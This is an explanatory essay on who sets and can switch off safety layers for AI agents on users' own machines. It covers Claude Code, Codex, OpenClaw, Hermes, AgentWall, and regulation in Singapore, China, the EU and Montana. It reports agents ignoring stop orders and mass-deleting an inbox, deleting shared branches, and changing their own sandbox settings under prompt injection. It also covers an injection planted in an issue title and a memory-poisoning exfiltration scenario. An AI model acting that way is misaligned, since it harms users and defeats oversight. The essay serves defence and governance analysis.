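# Who sets the rules when AI agent safety layers run on users' own machines

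## What a local safety layer does and who can change it

A local agent is an AI system that acts on its user's own computer. It can run commands, edit files and use the accounts the user has signed in to, for many steps without further instruction. Two examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both used mainly for programming. Because a wrong command can delete files or expose a password, these products come with a safety layer, which is software that checks the agent's proposed actions before they run and allows, blocks, asks about or records them. Most of this software runs on the same computer as the agent, so whoever administers that computer can usually change it. The agent's developer, an employer or a government may want different rules.

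### The agent loop

The cycle at the core of Codex is typical, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it from the developer's side. A program on the user's machine combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the resulting text, the prompt, to a language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

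The model produces only text, usually on the developer's servers. Nothing happens to the user's files until the program on the user's machine turns some of that text into a command. A safety layer at this point can stop an action regardless of what led the model to propose it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four possible causes of a dangerous proposal. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, or pursue a goal of its own. It may also be steered away from the user's task by instructions hidden in a web page, file or message, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's staff have seen an agent delete shared branches of a code repository after it misread an instruction, and upload an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Prompt injection is possible because the output of each tool call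 goes into the same prompt as the user's request. When the agent opens a web page, the model receives the page's text alongside the user's instructions and can mistake one for the other.

### Kinds of safety layer

The simplest layer is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. All this happens on the user's machine, and how well it works depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, point out that frequent prompts tire people until they approve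 without much thought. Codex and Claude Code also offer a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts.

A policy file, also on the user's machine, reduces the number of approval prompts by listing in advance which actions are allowed, denied or need approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad ban therefore overrides a narrow permission, so an owner who denies every command of a cloud provider's tool cannot then allow one harmless command of it. Claude Code enforces these rules whatever the model attempts, whereas an instruction in the prompt to leave a folder alone only influences what the model attempts. Rules about commands are limited because they compare text. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form in which the agent usually writes a command and is not a security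 boundary around the program the command runs. It refers readers to the sandbox for that.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, however a command is worded. On the user's machine, the operating system enforces these limits. By default, commands that Codex runs have no network access and can write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI explains that any program these commands start inherits the same limits, and that Codex asks the user for permission only when a task has to go beyond them. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools the user connects from elsewhere must provide their own protection. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, containers managed by OpenAI replace the local sandbox, and the agent has no access to the user's computer.

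A classifier can decide whether to allow an action in place of asking the user to approve it. The classifier here is an AI model that judges whether a proposed action is dangerous and blocks it if so. In Claude Code the verdict normally comes from a server, and the program on the user's machine acts on it.

Logs let someone reconstruct what the agent tried and who approved it, but they don't block anything. Codex doesn't export these logs by default. According to OpenAI's description of its own practice, an organisation that turns on export can collect approval decisions, command results and network requests that the sandbox refused, as well as the text of users' prompts if it enables a further setting.

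### AgentWall, an example in full

AgentWall is a free, open-source program that combines permission prompts, a policy file and a log, and leaves all of them in the owner's hands. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, presents it as a checkpoint between an agent and the tools that the agent calls. It works with several agents, among them Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent whose owner sets every rule. A typical run has eight steps:

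1. The user gives the agent a goal.
2. The agent breaks the task down and proposes an action.
3. AgentWall intercepts the proposal.
4. A policy engine compares the proposal with the rules in the policy file.
5. The engine allows the action, denies it or refers it to the user.
6. If the rules or the user permit the action, an execution component carries it out.
7. AgentWall logs the outcome.
8. The user can inspect the record, during the run or afterwards.

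AgentWall's rules are lines in a text file in the user's home folder. Glama's *agentwall*, a directory entry that reproduces the project's own description, lists the default rules for version 0.9.1. They block access to stored login keys and cloud credentials, changes to the files that configure the command line, and commands that feed a download straight into another program. AgentWall asks the user before deleting a folder and everything in it, running commands with administrator rights, or doing anything outside the project folder. The rules allow work inside the project folder, up to 30 commands a minute. AgentWall also asks the user about any call that matches no rule. If the user does not answer a request in the browser within 30 seconds, AgentWall denies it.

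AgentWall checks allow rules before ask rules, while Claude Code checks ask rules first. Given the same lists, an action that matches both kinds of rule should run without a prompt in AgentWall but trigger one in Claude Code.

Aravind tested version 0.8.1 on a Mac with the default rules at the time. A script sent 14 tool calls through AgentWall and compared each decision with the expected one.

| Expected decision | Tool calls | As expected |
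|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read a project file; write a project file; list a folder | 3 of 3 |
| Deny | Read a login key; read cloud credentials; run a script straight from the internet; run a string of text as a command; delete a database table; change a command-line start-up file; break a rule that the tester had just added | 7 of 7 |
| Ask | Install software as administrator; delete database rows; delete a temporary folder | 2 of 3 |
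| Deny from the 31st call on | Send 35 commands within a minute | 1 of 1 |

Thirteen decisions came out as expected, and a decision took about 0.2 milliseconds on average, far less than most commands take. In the one miss, AgentWall refused to delete a folder in the directory for temporary files when it should have asked the user. The default rules banned deleting everything from the root of the disk, which has the path "/". AgentWall compared only the beginning of the path, and every full path on a Mac begins with "/", so the ban also blocked this harmless deletion. Aravind classes this as a problem of precision, not safety, because the action did not run. That is fair for one case, but Aravind also observes that people eventually bypass a system that interrupts them over trivial operations, so over-blocking also reduces safety. The later default rules that Glama reproduces contain no such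 ban and require asking the user before a recursive deletion.

The test shows that the engine applied these rules to these calls largely as intended, with a delay nobody would notice. It provides little evidence about safety in use, because no model took part. The script submitted the calls itself, so the test didn't measure how often a real agent proposes something the rules don't cover, or how often a tired user approves it. Aravind also picked the cases, so the overall accuracy of 92.9% can't be generalized beyond them. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) say of their own, much larger test set that confidence intervals add nothing when the cases are not a sample of a population. Even if Aravind's 14 cases were a random sample, getting 13 right would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%.

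In larger tests, Gong and colleagues ran their own rule-based layer, CSAgent, on three agent benchmarks. They report that it blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, but increased delay by 6.83% and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees and 1,052 dangerous ones, most of them synthetic.

### Administrator rights

The user is not the opponent in any of these tests. Gong and colleagues assume that the user's instructions are benign and that the operating system works as it should. Aravind does not claim to defend fully against malicious users with administrative access, or against attackers who already control the machine. The reason is that someone with administrator rights can change any software or setting on a computer, including its protections.

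Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, and the May 2026 version counts administrators as part of the system's trusted base. Administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates, so Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the core of Windows as a security boundary. The same reasoning appears in Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an archived list from the days of Windows 2000, whose sixth law is that "a computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy". Somebody has to install software, manage accounts and set policies, and the control needed for those tasks extends to the machine's protections and to the records of what happened on it. There are narrow exceptions, such as a Windows feature in the 2026 criteria that should protect cryptographic keys even from an attacker with administrator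 rights. But such a feature does not force anyone to run an agent behind a safety layer.

The owner hardly needs administrator rights to change AgentWall. The policy file sits in the user's own folder, edits take effect at once, and built-in commands uninstall the program and clear the logs. This fits AgentWall's purpose of holding the agent to the owner's wishes, which may change. But the agent normally runs with much the same powers as its user, and a safety layer would be of little use if the agent could edit its rules. Codex, for example, keeps its settings folder inside a project read-only for the commands it runs in the sandbox.

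When someone other than the user sets a rule, whether it holds depends on who has administrator rights. An employer can install managed settings that override the user's own, and Anthropic offers a sample file that turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore the user's permission rules. On a laptop, such a file binds employees only as long as they lack the rights to replace it. Logs have the same weakness, so the old Microsoft list recommends keeping one system's records on another system with a different administrator.

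### Limits outside the machine

A local administrator cannot change some limits because they do not run on the machine. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and while the model runs on the developer's server, changing files on the user's computer does not alter that training. The server can also check what passes through it, as Anthropic's does with a probe that scans tool output for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the output reaches the model. Anthropic says it can also turn off Claude Code's classifier mode from its side, in which case new sessions that would have used it start with manual permission prompts.

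Limits set through training or on a server also have gaps. Training makes a behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a model that reliably declines harmful requests can still misjudge which folder the user meant. A server receives only what the local program sends, and its decision to block a command on the user's machine takes effect only if that program enforces it.

Much of this no longer applies when the model runs on the user's own hardware. NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes instructions for combining Pi, an open-source agent program, with a local model and OpenShell, a sandbox that controls the agent's privileges and its access to files and network addresses. The model's developer has no server in this setup, and so no remote probe, verdict or off switch. The effects of training remain because they are part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which are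 now on the user's disk. But the developer can no longer correct those weights, observe how they perform or withdraw them. Any limit firmer than training has to come from the sandbox, which the owner also administers. Even an agent that normally uses a remote model may let the user choose a local one. Bolin explains that the model's address is a setting in Codex, and the user can point it to any server that implements the same interface.

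### Four rule-setters and four questions

Four parties may want to write the rules for a local agent. The owner of the machine usually has administrator rights over it. The developer makes the agent and chooses its defaults. An employer may own the machine someone else works on, or be responsible for the data on it. The state acts mostly through the other three. For example, a law can require a developer to build in a safeguard, or make a company liable for damage.

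Several parties can set the rules in one product. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second AI agent in Codex that decides on requests to leave the sandbox so that the user doesn't have to. OpenAI supplies this reviewer's default policy. Users can write their own in a local settings file, but an employer's version takes precedence over the user's.

The cases in the following sections differ in who writes the rules, who can switch them off, who sees the data and who bears the loss when harm occurs. With AgentWall, the machine's owner writes the rules and can switch them off, although many owners will presumably start from Aravind's defaults. AgentWall keeps its logs on the owner's machine, and its control page works only from there. But if the agent uses a remote model, the loop sends the conversation so far to that model's server at every round, including whatever the agent has read from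 the owner's files. AgentWall is released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law permits. If a rule fails and the agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner bears the loss first and would need a legal claim against somebody else to shift it.

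## OpenClaw: an agent whose owner sets every rule

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. It usually uses a remote model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It can read and write files, run programs, browse the web and send email, and it keeps a memory between conversations. Owners extend it with skills, which are files of instructions and code for particular tasks. OpenClaw has its own permission prompts, policy settings and sandbox, but the owner has to turn most of them on.

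Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after Anthropic complained about its trademark, and settled on the current name on 30 January 2026. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, and other developers had made 47,700 copies of it to work on. Stars measure interest, not installations, but few projects get so many so quickly. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Tencent and Z.ai, two Chinese technology companies, announced services based on OpenClaw. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with 933 contributors, 569 of them new, according to OpenClaw.

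### One trusted operator

The central component is the gateway, a program on the owner's machine that connects the chat apps, the model and the agent's tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who don't trust one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines. Anyone who can change the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. Anyone who can message an agent that has tools can direct it to use them, so a colleague in a shared Slack channel can have it run a command just as the owner can.

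By default, OpenClaw's agent runs commands directly on the host machine, rather than in a sandbox, without asking for permission. Other products offer this behavior as an optional bypass mode. OpenClaw's documentation calls the default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

The maintainers reason that most failures happen because somebody messages the agent and it does what they ask, not because of clever exploits. They advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. They apply the same reasoning to bug reports, and normally close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. The default settings include no command policy or sandbox, so a web page with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a private file, and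 the maintainers would not count that as a flaw in OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's *Security* states that the program "ships with conservative defaults", whereas *Case Study* (2026), a guide by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls OpenClaw's configurations "permissive by default". Both descriptions are fair because they refer to different settings. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a code that the owner has to approve. These settings restrict who can give the agent orders, but they do little to restrict what it does with an order or with instructions it finds while carrying one out.

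### Defaults since May 2026

The main default has not changed. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands on the host without approval, which the project calls "YOLO", as the standard behaviour. On 25 November, the guide still listed full access with prompts off as the default. Several other settings did change, some becoming more cautious and others less.

| Setting | May 2026 | After version 2.0 |
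|---|---|---|
| Commands on the host | Run without permission prompts | Unchanged |
| Sandbox | Off until the owner turns it on | Unchanged |
| A required prompt that nobody can answer | OpenClaw lets the command run | OpenClaw blocks the command |
| Dangerous code in a new plugin | A built-in scan blocks critical findings | No built-in blocking; OpenClaw warns about unfamiliar sources |
| Edits outside the workspace with the patch tool | Permitted only by a setting on the list of dangerous ones | Permitted by default on the host, as of November |
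| Lasting changes to settings at the agent's request | A short list of settings | Under full access, any permitted change, without asking |

The project now leaves it to owners to decide whether to block plugins, which are add-ons that run inside the gateway. In May, OpenClaw scanned a plugin before installation and refused it if the scan found something critical. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, owners who wanted automatic blocking had to supply their own checking program. Version 2.0 also added protections, including, according to TechSpot, masked password requests that keep passwords out of the chat history and one-time approvals that expire when an automation changes its behaviour.

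The last row of the table matters most for the owner's control over the agent. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* explains that when an agent with full access requests a lasting change, such as installing a plugin or configuring a service, the gateway applies it without anyone's approval. An owner can require approval for all such changes with one setting. The agent can't approve an increase in its own permissions, and the gateway rechecks the agent's authority just before each change. But by default, the agent's commands run with the owner's privileges, which normally include access to the folder where OpenClaw keeps its settings.

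The maintainers have built an alternative to the default. In "auto" mode, a command on the owner's list of allowed commands runs at once. A second model reviews any other command and can allow it once, refuse it, or send the owner a permission prompt if it is unsure. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and must find a safer way or ask. Three refusals in a row bring in a human. OpenClaw now recommends this mode for coding agents. Its *Safer Than YOLO* concedes that running everything without asking is too blunt to be the only good option for everyday use, but adds, "We are not changing the default today." The project would consider making auto the default for more users if it proves useful.

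### Hermes Agent

A competing agent, Hermes Agent from the AI company Nous Research, gives its owner similar freedom but, unlike OpenClaw, restricts commands by default. According to Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*, a new installation compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If a command matches, a second model estimates the risk, and Hermes runs the command, blocks it or asks the owner. If the owner doesn't answer within 300 seconds, Hermes blocks the command.

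A Hermes owner can switch these approvals off, but two sets of rules stay in force. The first is a short built-in blocklist of commands that hardly anyone wants an agent to run, such as erasing the whole disk. Hermes refuses these even if the owner has chosen "allow always", and no setting overrides the list. The second is a set of deny rules that the owner writes. For example, an owner can forbid the agent to overwrite shared code and then let it work without asking for the rest of the day. In OpenClaw, full access removes both the ordinary prompts and the requirement that a command be on the allowed list in one step.

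Neither set of rules confines a determined attacker. Nous Research describes deny rules as a guardrail against an "honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends a container or a separate machine for anything hostile. Because the rules compare text, they share the weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in Claude Code's command rules. For example, one pattern in the guide bans "git push --force" but doesn't match the short form "-f", which Git also accepts, so a careful owner would ban both. Hermes also blocks its file-editing tools from files that hold passwords and keys, but terminal commands run with the owner's permissions and can still reach those files.

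The built-in blocklist is the only rule here that the owner did not write and cannot switch off in the settings, but someone with administrator rights can still alter or remove the program. The list works because few owners would go to that trouble to let an agent erase their disk.

### Security record

By late April 2026, five months after OpenClaw's release, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it. IMDA reports that over 100 were rated high severity and over 10 critical, the class that can let a remote attacker take over a system without logging in. By then, OpenClaw had published more than 100 updates. One of the flaws, in versions before 2026.4.20, let an agent under prompt injection change settings reserved for the operator, including the sandbox policy, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001*.

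The total partly reflects the code, which began as a hobby project written largely with AI, and partly how many people were looking. It doesn't count victims. A later audit was more reassuring. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low, and that OpenClaw repaired all those that needed action. One team's findings aren't comparable with a total of everything anyone has recorded, but the absence of a critical finding suggests that the worst holes had become harder to find. Trail of Bits repeatedly found that OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another, or lost track of a permission during a request with many steps.

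Other problems came from skills that owners added. Scans by the firm Koi Security, cited by IMDA, found 341 malicious skills on the public marketplace ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Macs. Updating OpenClaw's own code does not fix this, because a skill works with whatever powers the owner has given the agent.

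Some owners also left their agent's control panel reachable from the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 8 March that the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of these OpenClaw panels. On a misconfigured panel, a stranger could read every password and access key the agent used, along with months of private messages, and could change what the agent showed its owner, for instance by filtering out a warning. The gateway normally accepts only local connections, so many of these owners had presumably opened it themselves to reach their agent from elsewhere, or had used one of the ready-made container images, which accept outside connections by default.

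Thousands of people got OpenClaw without asking for it. On 28 January an attacker posted a problem report to the project behind Cline, an AI coding assistant, and hid an instruction in the report's title. An AI agent that sorted such reports followed the instruction. The attacker then used further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on users' machines.

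The best-known incident occurred in late February and involved no attacker. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox en masse. From her phone, she ordered it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Yue's instruction was only text in a prompt and could not block anything. A permission prompt enforced by the gateway might have blocked the agent, though OpenClaw's command approvals cover commands on the host, and an agent can also delete mail through a connected email service. Yue is a specialist in AI safety, so it is hard to blame ignorance. Her difficulty in stopping the agent was a separate failure, because she was relying on it to read and obey her message while it was ignoring her.

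### The case for owner control

OpenClaw's maintainers argue that the project should protect people "without taking away operator choice". The owner knows what is on the machine, and the developer does not. A spare computer with nothing on it hardly needs permission prompts, while a laptop with a company's accounts on it does, so one default can't suit both. The agent also needs access to be useful. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, who sees a fundamental tension because such systems become both more interesting and more dangerous as owners give them more access. He also thinks it's good that hobbyists are trying OpenClaw first, since others can learn from its failures before large companies depend on it.

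Open code also supports the case, because anyone can read what OpenClaw does with a command, and owners can change rules they dislike. The long list of vulnerabilities is partly evidence that outsiders do inspect the code and that the maintainers fix the problems they report. But few owners can read code well enough to judge it, so most have to trust that someone else has checked it, and for a time hardly anyone had checked the code on ClawHub.

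The third attraction is independence from a vendor. TechSpot, which thinks most people have moved on to agents inside apps they already pay for, says OpenClaw still offers ownership, since people can use their own hardware, model and data without a subscription. No company can remotely withdraw the program or tighten its rules, as Anthropic can with Claude Code's classifier mode. The independence is incomplete as long as a remote provider runs the model and receives the owner's data. An owner can switch to a local model, but the OpenClaw project warns that smaller and older models resist prompt injection less well, and advises against using them for agents with tools. Owners without the hardware for a large model may therefore gain privacy and independence but end up with an agent that is easier to manipulate.

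All this assumes that the owner has made a choice, which the people who received OpenClaw through Cline had not. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that many people are "just spinning this up on their laptop", without isolating it from anything. Shea-Blymyer expects that most average users will not fully understand the security problems. IMDA accepts that owners may trade safety for usefulness but wants them to do so intentionally, not because they overlooked the default settings. None of them counted how many owners had looked at the settings, so the size of the problem is unknown.

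This objection is to the default, not to the owner's right to change it. An agent can start with prompts on and let its owner turn them off, as Hermes does. The best defense of OpenClaw is that people tire of frequent prompts, so a cautious default protects them less than it seems to. That is a reason to prefer auto mode or a short list of forbidden commands over a prompt for everything, but a weaker reason to have no check at all on a new owner's machine.

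Autonomy also justifies only the risks that owners take for themselves. An agent with an email account can leak messages that other people sent its owner. Willison (2026) describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. When only the owner is harmed, the owner usually bears the loss, because OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims warranties and liability, and EU product liability law exempts some free software.

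### Singapore's case study

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, applies Singapore's governance framework for AI agents and draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its advice is not binding, and IMDA recommends more caution for businesses than for people experimenting at home.

Individuals should keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, and off their main computer. IMDA suggests a dedicated device or a rented cloud machine, and warns that a container may not isolate the agent well enough by itself because the container shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine. The agent should not have administrator rights. Several agents with narrow jobs are safer than one that can do everything, since an attacker who takes over the calendar agent can reach only the calendar.

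IMDA recommends that a human approve irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting important data, before the agent takes them. It wants the system to enforce this, because an agent may forget or bypass a request in its prompt, much as Yue's did. It also advises owners to test the safeguard by asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it stops and shows what it intends to delete.

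Approving actions one by one has limits, which IMDA illustrates with an attack on the agent's memory. An attacker plants an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and separately plants another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each sounds sensible on its own, but weeks later the agent writes a report, follows both instructions and sends the company's financial data to the attacker. A person who sees only the individual steps may well approve them all.

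IMDA's most demanding recommendation is that the off switch, the rules on outgoing connections and the logging should belong to a separate layer that the agent can neither reach nor modify. IMDA does not consider an agent contained if it can disable these controls. One way to keep controls out of the agent's reach is to send all its traffic through a proxy, a program between the agent and the internet that controls which services the agent may contact. The proxy can also hold the passwords. The agent sends a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password, so a hijacked agent has no passwords to steal.

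This advice is compatible with owner control, since the owner can still change the safeguards but the agent can't. That separation is hard to achieve on a single laptop, because OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the account that installs it and can do whatever the owner can do from that account. A second account or machine solves this but adds some expense and inconvenience. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA version that IMDA mentions as more secure, saves the owner some of the work by running OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox. But someone still has to know that NemoClaw exists and choose it, and the people who most need IMDA's advice are probably the least likely to set up a proxy.

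### China and the European Union

China went beyond advice in March 2026, when the authorities moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. They cited data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for companies building on OpenClaw. In restricting agencies and state-owned firms, the state acted much like an employer deciding what may run on its own machines. The restrictions did not specify which safeguards private owners must keep on at home.

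European Union data protection law draws a similar line. The General Data Protection Regulation, which national data protection authorities enforce, does not apply to what a person does purely for personal or household purposes. Someone who has OpenClaw sort a private inbox is probably exempt, even though the inbox contains other people's data. A business that lets the agent read customers' messages is not exempt and must protect the data with security suited to the risk. It would have trouble justifying an agent with full access, no sandbox and no prompts. The authorities can therefore press organisations to tighten OpenClaw's settings, but they cannot do the same with most private owners.

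### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to keep governments from going much further. In April 2025 Montana became the first US state to enact a right-to-compute law. The law requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. The act defines computational resources to include software as well as hardware.

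Whether the act would block a mandatory safety layer depends on what the law required. Suppose Montana required developers to ship agents with permission prompts on but let owners turn them off. An owner could still use the computer for anything lawful after changing a setting. The state could argue that the requirement barely restricts private use, or that it is about as narrow as a safeguard can be.

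A ban on switching the prompts off would be much harder to defend. It would directly limit what people do with their own machines, and the state would have to explain why warnings, safer defaults or liability for damage were not enough. The state's case would be weakest where the agent endangers only its owner's files, and stronger where the agent sends messages or reaches other people's systems, because the state would then be protecting the public. The act itself accepts some precautions of this kind, since it requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to draw up a risk management policy.

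The act restricts government, not private parties. An employer in Montana can still impose managed settings, and a developer can still build in a rule that owners dislike. A restriction on the state's own office computers, like China's, would hardly affect private use. A state law also cannot block a valid federal requirement, and a later Montana legislature could repeal the act or make an exception to it. The act therefore mainly limits state agencies and local governments, along with older or vaguer laws that a court might otherwise read broadly enough to cover private computers.

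Even if a mandate survived a challenge, owners would still have administrator rights on their own machines. If a state ordered OpenClaw's foundation to lock the prompts on, any owner could install one of the thousands of copies without the lock. To have much effect, the rule would have to bind someone the owner depends on, most plausibly the company whose server runs the model.

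## Claude Code: developer defaults and what users do with them

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the models behind it, and runs those models on its own servers or a cloud partner's, so it has more control over its safety layer than OpenClaw's maintainers have over theirs. Anthropic writes the built-in rules, updates them often and sets the defaults. The machine's owner can still loosen or tighten most of these rules and defaults. In August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default so that, in new sessions, a classifier decides whether to allow most of the actions for which Claude Code used to ask permission.

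### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code takes without asking. There are six modes, and users can switch between most of them mid-session with a keystroke.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder; commands that only read | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
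| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most actions, after a check by the classifier | The classifier blocks them and Claude looks for another way |
| Don't ask | What manual mode permits, plus actions the user has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few deletions still bring up a prompt |

A user's deny rules hold in every mode, even bypass. According to Anthropic, bypass mode still prompts before the most destructive deletions, such as erasing the home folder, although an owner can now turn off that prompt too. The owner has to enable bypass mode before a session starts. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning with a prompt to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't damage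 the rest of the computer.

Settings files that come with a project can't switch on auto or bypass mode. Otherwise, downloading a stranger's code could relax the safety layer on a developer's own machine.

### How auto mode decides

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

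In auto mode, Claude Code still applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules first, so a narrow allow rule, such as one for a single test command, lets an action run without further review. Claude Code then lets through file reads and edits inside the project folder, because version control makes those edits easy to review and undo. But edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run when a command line starts, go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them.

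Most other actions go to the classifier, including the command that deletes the branches. As Anthropic described it in its engineering account, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

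The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action. Removing the tool output prevents hostile text on a web page from influencing the classifier directly. But without this text, the classifier can't always determine where something came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, for instance, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. Anthropic tried including the missing text and got worse results on its test of overeager actions.

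The classifier's decisions depend heavily on what the user said. A request to overwrite shared history on a named branch authorises the agent to do so, but a general request to clean up the repository doesn't. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent would have had more force under this arrangement, because a separate model would have applied it. It could still have failed, because Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

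When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these thresholds. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of the task. If the review runs on a server that gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

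False alarms are tolerable because the agent can continue after a block. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. The software company Gusto found a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. On the same assumptions, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 actions, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the classifier prevented.

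### What Anthropic fixes and what others fill in

Anthropic gives the classifier a fixed set of instructions with slots for local policy. The fixed part explains how to work out what an action will do, even when the agent hides a command inside a script, and how to tell whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic fills the slots with default entries, which users and employers can extend.

| Part | Anthropic's default | What users and employers can change |
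|---|---|---|
| Method of judging actions and consent | Fixed instructions | Nothing |
| Trusted places | The project folder and the code servers already linked to it | Add their own servers, storage and internal sites |
| Absolute bans | Sending private data to outsiders | Add bans or replace the list |
| Ordinary bans | Risky actions such as mass deletion or releasing software to customers | Add bans, replace the list, or lift a ban by asking for the exact action |
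| Exceptions to ordinary bans | A narrow list, such as installing software the project already declares | Add exceptions or replace the list |
| Return to permission prompts | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Nothing |

The entries are ordinary sentences, not text patterns, and Anthropic advises people to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. This avoids one weakness of command rules, which miss a command when it is written differently, but it makes the result less predictable because a model has to interpret each sentence. Employees can't remove entries that their employer adds through managed settings.

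According to the documentation, owners can replace the whole list of absolute bans, including the ban on leaking data, although Anthropic's announcement of the new default describes such leaks as something the classifier never approves. Anthropic advises owners to replace the list only if they intend to take full responsibility for it. With the ban in place, a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

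Auto mode also suspends some permissions that users have granted. Many people who tire of prompts write a rule that allows every shell command, or every script in a language such as Python. If these rules stayed in force, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Claude Code therefore sets the rules aside while auto mode is on and restores them when the user switches to another mode, without altering the settings file. The developer overrides the user's written rule, but only in a mode that the user can leave at any time.

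### How users loosen the protections

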